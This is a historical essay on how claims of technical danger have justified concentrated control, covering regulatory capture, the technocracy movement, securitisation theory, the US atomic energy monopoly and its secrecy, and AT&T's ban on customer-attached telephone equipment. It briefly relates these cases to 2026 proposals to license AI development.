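# How appeals to technical safety have been used to justify concentrated power, and what this means for AI

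## How a claim about danger becomes a claim to authority

Governments and companies have often argued that a technology is too dangerous to leave to ordinary politics, open markets or public debate, and that a few experts or officials should therefore control it. They have made this argument about atomic energy, telephones, aviation, population policy, encryption and, recently, artificial intelligence. A small example from American roads shows how it works. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, with good reason, since heavy trucks damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway for freight between them. The same load damages a road equally in both cases. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler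 took the double limit as clear evidence that the railways had influenced the rules.

Stigler also compared each state's weight limits with the number of trucks on its farms, the average length of a railway haul (trucks hurt the railways most on short hauls) and the share of its highways with a good surface. The limits varied with all three in the direction he expected, so road conditions explained part of the law and the interests of farmers and railways explained another part. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance.

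In this report, a *safety rationale* is an argument that someone should hold a power because preventing a technical danger requires it. "Safety" includes national security and the integrity of a system, such as a telephone network, when people made the argument in those terms. *Concentrated power* is control over an important decision or resource by a few people or bodies whom others cannot easily check, replace or avoid. *Legitimation* is the process by which people come to accept that someone is entitled to hold a power. The term covers only acceptance, since people can accept a power that nobody should have or refuse one that would have done them good.

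### Rule by engineers

Technocracy means rule by technical experts, or the view that experts should decide because the questions are technical. An early version came from the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon. In 1819 he asked his readers to imagine France losing three thousand of its best scientists, artists and craftsmen overnight, and then losing thirty thousand princes, ministers, bishops and rich landowners instead. He thought the first loss would cripple the country and the second would only sadden it. He concluded that the useful people should be in charge, and his argument did not depend on fear of any danger.

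In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen warned that modern industry was becoming too interconnected for business owners to run safely. He described it as a single machine in which each plant depends on the rest. Owners ran it for profit and regularly held down output to keep prices up, a practice Veblen called sabotage. A loosely connected system could absorb this, but the connections were tightening, and Veblen thought the date "may not be far distant" when the ordinary amount of business sabotage would bring the whole system to "a fatal collapse". Once industry reached that point, only "production engineers without a commercial interest" could safely run it. Veblen was more cautious than his followers. He allowed that the engineers' best "may not be good enough", and in his closing chapter, on a "soviet of technicians", he judged an American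 takeover of this kind a remote prospect, partly because the engineers were still loyal to their employers.

Howard Scott, an engineer whose credentials some people doubted, turned the idea into a movement and founded Technocracy Inc. in 1933. Its textbook was M. King Hubbert's *Technocracy Study Course*, which first appeared in 1934. Hubbert also argued from people's dependence on industry. Almost 100 million Americans lived in towns and relied for food, water and heat on the "uninterrupted operation" of railways, power plants and factories. He argued that only technically trained people knew what kept these going, so they should run them and everything else. His plan had no public elections. Some ninety industries and public services, each with its own director, would cover North America. The directors and a few others, about a hundred people in all, would form a Continental Control and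 choose a Continental Director from among themselves. The Director would serve until retirement unless two-thirds of the Control voted for removal.

Hubbert's model for running a continent was the engineering side of the Bell telephone system, where 300,000 people got their posts by appointment and kept them if the telephones worked. This argument is stronger than it sounds, because a circuit that violates Ohm's law fails no matter who ordered it, and a manager who cannot keep the lines up is soon found out. But running a continent lacks the single agreed purpose of a telephone system, and experiments can't settle whether people should have more houses, more steel or more leisure.

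The plan also abolished money, which people can save, steal or gamble away. Hubbert feared that money led to "concentration of control in a few hands", although the plan itself gave complete authority to about a hundred people. Citizens would instead receive certificates denominated in energy and spend them on goods priced by the energy used to make them, while the administration kept a continuous record of what each person consumed. Technocracy, Inc.'s *Energy Accounting* (1955) later presented this as a kind of ballot: "The only real vote is purchasing power."

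Press interest peaked in the winter of 1932–33 and fell away after Scott gave a national radio address that critics found confusing. The movement lasted longer in western Canada. *The Last Utopians* (Argyle, 2018) recounts that in October 1939 Scott told fifteen hundred people in Winnipeg that the economy would collapse within four years. The Canadian government banned the organisation the following June and lifted the ban in October 1943, when Scott's four years ended without a collapse. Scott still filled a Vancouver arena with five thousand people in 1947, but the post-war boom removed the movement's main argument, and sixty years later it had a few dozen active members in Canada.

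### Control by feedback

The technocrats had wanted a round-the-clock inventory of everything produced and consumed, so that output could follow use. In the 1940s this kind of arrangement became the subject of a science when the mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the study of control through feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. A thermostat, the standard example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. It keeps repeating this loop, so nobody needs to predict how cold the night will be. But feedback cannot correct a faulty sensor or a foolish setting. When officials run an economy or a population on the same principle, the people affected may have no way to change the setting, as they could in their own homes.

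### How danger justifies authority

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes *securitisation* as presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures outside normal politics. The threat need not be military. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the book's other sectors as environmental, economic, societal and political. On this account, "security" is a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. A speaker says that something, such as the nation, must survive, names what threatens it, and asks for measures that the rules would normally forbid. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it and tolerates breaking the rules.

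Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, added an important step for technical subjects, which they called *technification*. It means presenting an issue as one that only experts can resolve, and the technology as serving a politically neutral end. Alarm makes the issue urgent, and the appeal to expertise disqualifies most people who might object. They studied computer security, where few outsiders could judge a forecast and military or business secrecy hid much of the evidence. The disasters officials warned of, such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor", had never happened. Sceptics could call them exaggerated, but nobody could show that they were impossible, and the scale of the imagined loss made the sceptics look reckless.

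Securitisation theory deliberately does not judge whether a threat is real. Buzan had earlier defined an extreme form of securitisation as "a tendency both to exaggerate threats and to resort to excessive countermeasures". Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because calling one threat exaggerated implies that another is real, and they treat security as a practice of argument that does not rest on verifiable fact. Their approach works for studying rhetoric, but a legislator deciding whether to grant a power has to judge the threat itself. Buzan's definition is more useful for that decision because it names two faults that can occur separately.

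Economists approached the subject by asking who benefits from regulation. *Regulatory capture* means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The usual citation is Stigler's 1971 article, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase there. Stigler held that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. His first example was a policy justified by national security. The United States restricted oil imports on the ground that it needed a domestic supply in wartime, which Stigler estimated cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. He argued that if defence had been the aim, a tariff would have been cheaper, because the Treasury would have kept the proceeds. The refiners did not ask for cash instead because new refiners would have entered the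 industry and shared it. On this view, an established industry wants control over who may enter more than anything else the state can give it. It often gets that control because each consumer loses too little to fight over, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign.

Stigler's evidence for his thesis was thin. He tested it on the dates when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, and conceded that the results were "not robust". More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Sam Peltzman, another economist, accepted Stigler's insight but not in its absolute form. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, where rules that require proof of safety may do good on balance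 but still favour large firms, which can bear the expense more easily than small innovators can.

Bruce Yandle saw this happen from inside government. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators economics. Instead, as he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he found that many regulators already knew plenty, and that people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He named his explanation after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had money to spend.

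Yandle called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), and it cannot show how much the bootleggers contributed to any particular law or whether the Baptists would have won without them. The presence of a bootlegger also does not show that the Baptists were mistaken about drink. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another regulatory economist with experience of several administrations, reports that the coalition appeared under all of them, but the winning moral argument varied widely from one administration to the next.

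### Telling sound claims from unsound ones

A control justified by safety may address a real danger and be proportionate to it, as when a weight limit matches the strength of the road. It may also address a real danger but go further than the danger requires, as in Texas and Louisiana. In other cases, someone may have invented or exaggerated the danger. An excessive control over a real danger should be reduced rather than abolished, since abolishing it would leave people exposed, but an invented danger doesn't justify any control.

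The sincerity of the people who raise an alarm is a poor guide to whether they are right or should get the power they ask for. Scott seems to have believed in the collapse he predicted, and he was wrong. The railways presumably cared more about freight than about road surfaces, but heavy trucks did damage the roads. During the First World War, the American government put experienced businessmen in charge of industrial production. Veblen granted that they honestly wanted to produce as much as possible, but he argued that their policies uniformly protected investments and shared out profits, because they only knew how to judge a factory by profit and loss. Veblen was hardly a neutral witness, and he admitted that output per worker rose appreciably under their management. Still, his point also applies to engineers and security officials, who can honestly ask for the wrong power out of professional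 habit.

Four questions avoid the need to read anyone's mind:

1. What danger did people claim, and on what evidence?
2. What control did they ask for?
3. Who outside could check the claim?
4. What happened to the power afterwards?

Canada's wartime ban on Technocracy Inc. shows how a government can use a claim about danger to justify control. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told the House of Commons in July 1940 that one of the group's aims was to overthrow the government by force, but according to Argyle nobody presented evidence that it had ever advocated violence. The government banned the group outright, and the police padlocked its premises and took its records and furniture. The courts provided a limited check. They acquitted one member and, on appeal, threw out a $25 fine against another, who had paid for a newspaper advertisement protesting against the ban. But these rulings applied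 only to individuals and left the ban in place. The government lifted it after three years without explanation, and in 2007 the national archive was still withholding some of the files. The danger seems to have been exaggerated, though the withheld files leave some room for doubt, and a country losing a war in Europe had reasons to be nervous.

Proposals made in 2026 to license or slow AI development raise the same questions, with the difficulty that nobody can yet answer the fourth.

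Most of the evidence comes from six historical cases: the American atomic energy monopoly, the Bell telephone monopoly, American aviation safety, two cybernetic plans for national economies (the Soviet OGAS and Chile's Cybersyn), China's one-child policy, and the American attempt to control encryption. In each, someone sought control on technical grounds, and enough time has passed to see the result. The cases are not a random sample. People remember abuses better than powers that were used modestly or never granted, so any list of famous cases makes safety rationales look worse than they are. To partly correct for this, the list includes aviation, where others could check the central authority, and encryption, where the government's appeal failed. Even so, the number of these cases that went badly is weak evidence of how often such appeals go badly in general.

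## The United States atomic energy monopoly, 1945 to 1979

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two atomic bombs, killing more than 100,000 people. The Army had built the bombs in the Manhattan Project, a programme so secret that most Americans learned of it only after the attack on Hiroshima. The danger was real, and within a year Congress had given the federal government control over the materials, the factories and much of the knowledge behind the bomb. It also gave the government the same control over nuclear power, an industry that did not yet exist.

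President Harry Truman (1946), in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, argued that only the government should own or produce fissionable materials, such as plutonium and uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He thought the disadvantages of a government monopoly were "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else have them. This was a strong argument for controlling the materials, because nobody can make an atomic bomb without them (the Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium), and in 1946 producing them took enormous plants that were hard to hide. Knowledge is much harder to control, because a physicist in another country can make the same discovery independently. Truman seems to have seen the difference, since he also asked Congress to make sure that controls on information did not stifle science.

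### The Army's bill and the scientists' bill

The War Department had a bill ready when the war ended. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, General Kenneth Royall and a private attorney, William Marbury, had worked on it to maintain maximum security and military control long after the war. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. The bill proposed a part-time commission that could include serving officers. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the House that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, testified to the same effect.

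Scientists disagreed about the bill. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, records that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, found it acceptable, with some misgivings. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to it. They had put up with military control during the war, but in peacetime they wanted to exchange results freely again, and they particularly disliked the penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaches of security. They went to Washington to lobby against the bill. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, and that the House committee began to overhaul the bill after many protests. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed it in the Senate, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his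 support.

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945. It put full-time civilians in charge and made the free circulation of basic science its leading principle on information. Groves objected that its security was weak, that the military had too small a role and that civilians would have custody of the weapons.

In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press the story of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which the defector Igor Gouzenko had exposed. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes Groves as not very concerned about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important. But the story badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. The case for secrecy was stronger than Groves knew, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union. American codebreakers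 did not find the first sign of a leak at Los Alamos until that December.

McMahon's committee rewrote the bill in April. It renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information", dropped a distinction between basic science and technical know-how, and gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee. The House then added FBI checks and heavier penalties. The scientists had protested against ten years in prison, but the final law allowed the death penalty, if the jury recommended it, for anyone who disclosed atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

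The scientists' lobbying had changed who held power over atomic energy much more than it had limited that power. TIME's *All Over Again* observed that the senators all wanted to keep the secret and argued only about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it, although scientists insisted there was no secret to guard. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

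### What Congress granted in 1946

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took ownership of all fissionable material in the country and compensated the previous owners. The AEC also owned every plant able to make enough of the material for a bomb. It could lend laboratories and hospitals only amounts too small for a weapon. Mining companies needed a licence to sell or move mined uranium. Congress also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and provided compensation.

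Five commissioners ran the AEC. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job. If the armed forces thought a decision harmed them, they could appeal to the President through the Secretary of War or the Navy. The President also had to approve the production of bombs at least once a year. Before the AEC could license any commercial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects and give Congress ninety days to consider the report.

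Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each house belonging to the same party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went through it. This was a real safeguard because eighteen elected politicians could check the AEC's claims against secret evidence, but other members of Congress and the public had to rely on what those eighteen told them. People could also challenge AEC decisions in court. Congress admitted in the Act that it could not foresee the effects of atomic energy and would have to revise the law, but it set no end date for any of the powers.

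The most unusual power was over information. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data the AEC had decided it could safely publish. Restricted data was secret from the moment it existed until an official decided to release it, whereas under ordinary classification a document becomes secret only when an official decides it should be.

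Wellerstein writes in *Restricted Data* (2021), his history of nuclear secrecy, that the law could be read to mean that weapons information is "born secret", no matter who produces it or where (quoted in Physics World). On that reading, a physicist working alone with pencil and paper could create a government secret. The AEC was never sure it had this power. In 1947 the Attorney General told it that Congress had probably meant to cover private work, but he suggested an amendment to remove the doubt, and Congress never passed one. In the 1960s AEC staff spent years drafting a rule on privately produced data. Justice Department lawyers doubted that the law supported it, and the commissioners shelved the last draft in 1969.

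The AEC lifted restrictions on much basic science in August 1948 but still effectively barred open work on uranium, plutonium and reactor design. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, complained to the Joint Committee in 1953 that the country had fenced off "an entire science". He pointed out that it had not done this for electronics, chemistry or aircraft, which mattered just as much to its security. He proposed that atomic information should be "born free" unless it fell into specific categories defined by Congress, such as weapon design. This would have kept secrecy where the danger was greatest and made officials justify any other secrecy.

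### The plan for an international monopoly

While Congress debated the McMahon bill, the State Department considered placing the monopoly under international control. Under-Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee appointed a panel chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electric power agency, with Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser. The panel doubted that a treaty banning bombs would work if each country kept its own nuclear plants, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and inspectors would always lag behind its owners.

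The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would have full control over the world's uranium and could inspect any plant that used much of it. Countries could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes, but none could have the bomb. This would have been an extraordinary concentration of power. But as Wellerstein notes, the plan relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy. That would have made it much easier for countries to check on one another than under American law.

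Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June, and Baruch changed it. He wanted countries to agree on penalties for violations in advance, with no Security Council veto to protect an offender. The United States would keep its few bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not building any. Oppenheimer and others thought these terms would make the plan fail. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that the United States disarm first and that each country then police itself.

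Each side asked the other to take the first risk. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and invited Soviet observers to watch. Stalin was secretly building his own bomb, and real inspection would have meant opening a closed society. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

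Oppenheimer's complaint about Baruch is partly justified, since the Baruch Plan let the United States keep its advantage during the most dangerous period. But Wellerstein doubts that any amount of goodwill would have persuaded Stalin, and he considers many of Baruch's changes astute, because inspections and violations have been the hardest problems in arms control ever since. The Acheson–Lilienthal panel was probably right that a world without bombs needed a central authority, but it had no way to make rival governments trust one.

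The failure also prolonged secrecy at home. The 1946 Act barred the AEC from sharing information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

### What officials kept secret

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC wrote to H. A. Fidler, who dealt with declassification, about medical experiments on humans. He asked that the AEC release no document on such experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that it classify such work as secret. The Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) quoted the memorandum when a presidential inquiry released it. For decades officials had said they kept such tests secret only to protect national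 security.

In one of the experiments, which began in 1945, doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), described in its 1995 final report how officials handled a paper on two of the patients. In December 1946 a medical officer recommended releasing the paper because it revealed nothing that the secrecy rules still protected. In February 1947 an AEC declassification officer refused. He found no statement that the patients had consented, and he worried about "a devastating lawsuit" and about how the public would react to the paper's "coldly scientific manner". In July the declassification officer at the Argonne laboratory asked again and reported that the laboratory's biology and health directors saw no harm to the national interest. The AEC still refused, because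 the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

New rules meant to protect patients made the secrecy worse. In April 1947 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that future experiments offer the patient some prospect of benefit, and that two doctors certify that the patient understood and agreed. The seventeen plutonium injections given before then met neither requirement. The AEC would declassify only the secret experiments that met both, so the ones that most needed outside scrutiny stayed secret. Data from the injections shaped safety procedures for plutonium workers, but a fuller report on them was not available to the public until 1971.

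ACHRE found that until at least April 1949, staff from public relations and the insurance branch reviewed medical research before the AEC released it. In 1947, the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed that research could be unclassified if, among other things, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or encourage claims against the AEC. The Deseret News' *Smoking Gun Targets Radiation Tests* (1994) quotes a December 1948 memo in which officials feared that one radiation study would help unions demand hazard pay and give "a powerful weapon" to lawyers for injured workers. The Deseret News also reported that government doctors at Oak Ridge did not tell some workers that they had illnesses probably caused by radiation.

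ACHRE could not rule out that some officials believed bad publicity threatened national security because the weapons programme needed public support. They may well have believed this, but a safety rationale that extends to embarrassing information would let an agency hide anything it wanted. The AEC rarely classified human research after about 1950, and by 1955 less than 5 percent of its medical programme was classified. ACHRE accepted that some secrecy was justified in many cases.

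Fallout, the radioactive dust from bomb tests, was harder to keep secret because anyone with the right instruments could measure it. On 1 March 1954, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini exposed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout, and this became international news. The government had been studying fallout in human tissue, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found that researchers had used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants. The committee found clear evidence of a public relations motive for this secrecy but had trouble finding a security motive.

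The AEC also managed the timing of unclassified material. In the March 1958 memorandum *Publication of Book on Medical Effects of Irradiation of Marshallese*, Salisbury (1958), the AEC's head of information services, sought agreement to delay the book until about August. An adviser had recommended the delay after Salisbury asked whether publishing the book during the coming tests would harm world opinion of them.

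Outsiders could check what the AEC said about fallout. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation paid for a National Academy of Sciences study involving about a hundred scientists, who took part as private citizens, although some also advised the government. From 1958 a citizens' group in St Louis collected baby teeth, in which researchers found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The patients who had received plutonium had no comparable protection, because only the AEC and its contractors held the evidence.

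### The Oppenheimer hearing

The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would have access to restricted data. Klaus Fuchs's spying made this a reasonable precaution. But it also let the AEC exclude critics from serious discussions of nuclear policy, because nobody could take part without a clearance.

Oppenheimer chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee until 1952, and in 1949 it advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the AEC suspended his security clearance. The charges covered his past associations with communists, most of which security officials had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

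A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board concluded that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners upheld the decision by four votes to one. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, dissented.

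Oppenheimer had given security officers false information during the war about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, so the concern about him had some basis. But the AEC had a much milder remedy. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the board that if the AEC did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could stop consulting him. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's 1954 decision against him in December 2022, after Oppenheimer's death in 1967. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) describes "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations".

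### Promoter and regulator

In August 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 Act with the Atomic Energy Act, *Public Law 703* (1954). It kept the restricted data category but let private companies own and run reactors under AEC licences, subject to hearings and court review. The AEC now had to encourage a nuclear power industry and also protect the public from it. Strict safety rules would raise the costs of the industry it was supposed to build up. The Joint Committee, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, did little to correct the resulting bias. According to the Stanford catalogue entry *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, the committee played "a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses" of atomic energy.

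The conflict surfaced in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build the Fermi reactor, an experimental design, near Detroit. The AEC's committee of safety experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC withheld this advice from the public and issued a construction permit anyway. Congress learned of the dispute from one of the commissioners and required the safety committee to publish its reports on reactor applications. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, partly because the owners would need further approval before running the plant. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, without harming the public.

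The AEC also asked its Brookhaven laboratory to update an earlier estimate of the worst possible reactor accident. The new work, in 1964 and 1965, suggested as many as 45,000 deaths, compared with 3,400 in the original. The laboratory assumed that the safety systems failed and did not estimate how likely that was, so the figure was a poor guide to the actual risk. But the AEC decided not to publish the work, and when the papers came out in 1973, the agency looked as if it had been hiding the danger.

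Brian Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991), a history of expert debate over nuclear power, helps explain why the arrangement broke down. Balogh argues that much of the early push for nuclear power came from experts and administrators inside the government, who had to create demand for it among utilities. For years they settled their disagreements in private. As ecologists, experts in radiation and health, and other specialists joined in, the disagreements became public, and opponents of nuclear plants could find qualified people to support them. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories questioned whether its rules were strict enough.

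Congress broke up the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research, promotion and weapons work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which soon became part of the Department of Energy. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. The split left the government's control over nuclear materials intact but ended the conflict of interest between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, which had never improved safety.

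### What the monopoly achieved

The monopoly's defenders can point to real successes. Civilian control lasted, although not quite in the form the scientists had wanted. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the AEC kept almost all the bombs under Truman, while the military took custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onwards. The armed forces still needed the President's authority to use them, either given directly or delegated in advance. No private company or individual ever acquired a bomb.

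Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than many people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. By 1979 five countries had openly built them, India had tested a device, and Israel almost certainly had some. Secrecy may have slowed the spread, but so may American alliances, the cost of a weapons programme, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which relies on inspecting nuclear materials.

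The best evidence that secrecy helped comes from the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. When American companies became interested in it in 1960, AEC officials worried that it would let countries make bomb material in small, easily hidden plants, so the AEC restricted the technology. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. His theft suggests that the engineering details were valuable and hard to work out independently, although it also shows that one well-placed person could defeat the controls.

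Secrecy did less to protect basic science, and in one case it alerted a Soviet scientist to the American bomb project. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading names in nuclear fission had vanished from American and British journals. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme. In 1946 McMahon's committee conceded that other nations could and would discover the same science, and that secrecy would give only temporary protection. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies.

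### *United States v. The Progressive*

The government first tried to enforce the idea of "born secret" against the press in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and written an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that he had no security clearance or access to restricted data. In February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors decided to print it unchanged, and the government sued.

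Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication on 26 March. American courts rarely block a publication in advance, and Warren recognised how serious this was. But he reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would make the right to publish worthless. That argument could justify blocking any publication linked to a large enough disaster, however unlikely the publication was to cause it. Morland's article might have saved a weapons programme some time, but the programme would still have needed plutonium, factories and an atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb.

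Some of the evidence was secret, so the editors could not see everything the government had told the judge about their article. In May a researcher for the defence found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government replied that it had declassified them by mistake, and Judge Warren kept the injunction. The lawsuit drew attention to the information it was meant to protect, because readers could infer from the government's objections that Morland had got something important right.

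In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out much the same information in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained a court order against a student paper in Berkeley that planned to print it. On 16 September another paper, the Madison *Press Connection*, published the letter, and the next day the government announced that it was dropping both cases. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November 1979 issue, after spending about $250,000 on legal fees. No appeal court ruled on whether the government can own an idea that a private citizen worked out independently. In 1980 the Department of Energy was still telling Congress that the "born classified" principle was vital to national security, and restricted data remains a category in American law.

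## The Bell telephone monopoly and the claim of harm to the network

Private companies can also claim power on grounds of safety. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the Bell System, which Hubbert had admired. For most of the twentieth century, it barred customers from attaching equipment from other suppliers to their telephone lines, arguing that such equipment could damage the network. The ban also forced customers to get their telephones from AT&T, whose subsidiary Western Electric made them.

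AT&T had a lawful monopoly on long-distance service, and on local service in areas with more than 80 percent of the country's telephones. Its control over the telephones themselves had a weaker basis. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Oakes, 1983), AT&T kept its monopoly on telephones after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired by cutting off customers who attached other companies' equipment. State regulators accepted the practice, and so did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) after Congress created it in 1934.

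The ban was part of AT&T's tariff, the document it filed with the regulator to set out its prices and conditions. According to History of Computer Communications, the wording dated from 1911, and AT&T applied the ban even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth.

### One electrical system

The National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, part of a 1970 study for the FCC, explains how a faulty device really could hurt people. Each customer's line was a pair of thin wires, packed into a cable with as many as 2,700 other pairs. Workers spliced these wires with bare hands because the work was too fine for rubber gloves, and the neighbouring lines stayed in use. A badly made device that ran on mains electricity could put 110 volts on the line, which could kill a worker but usually did not trigger the protective devices on telephone lines.

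A fault could also disturb other people's calls. Wires that lie close together pick up each other's signals, so engineers twisted each pair and kept its two wires electrically balanced. A device that connected one of the wires to the ground would upset the balance, and people on nearby lines might then hear the conversation. In tests, grounding one wire of one pair raised this crosstalk by 20 decibels, a hundredfold increase in power. The customer using the device might never notice the problem, because their own calls could sound normal.

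Long-distance calls shared equipment that could carry more than a thousand conversations at once, and a signal that was too strong could add noise to the others or knock out the service. AT&T therefore limited each customer's signal to about 0.06 milliwatts at the local exchange, averaged over three seconds. Unlike people who were only talking, people sending computer data had a reason to exceed this limit, because a stronger signal reduced their own errors even though it could disrupt other users' calls. The network also used a 2,600-hertz tone to control long-distance calls, so a device that made a similar tone could disconnect a call or cause a billing error.

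These were good reasons to control what customers' equipment did to the line, but none of them applied to a plastic book cover.

### The Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its manufacturer had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use by the mid-1950s. AT&T told sellers and users that the tariff prohibited it, and some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948 the manufacturer complained to the FCC, which held hearings in 1950 and issued an initial decision in AT&T's favor in 1951. The FCC heard further argument that November, then took more than four years to reach a final decision that was essentially the same.

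The FCC agreed that the cup did not physically harm the telephone system. AT&T had suggested that such a clumsy attachment might cause people to leave their telephones off the hook more often, but the FCC called this "largely conjectural". It ruled for AT&T because a user who pressed the cup to their face sounded quieter and somewhat distorted at the other end of the line, which the FCC considered a "public detriment".

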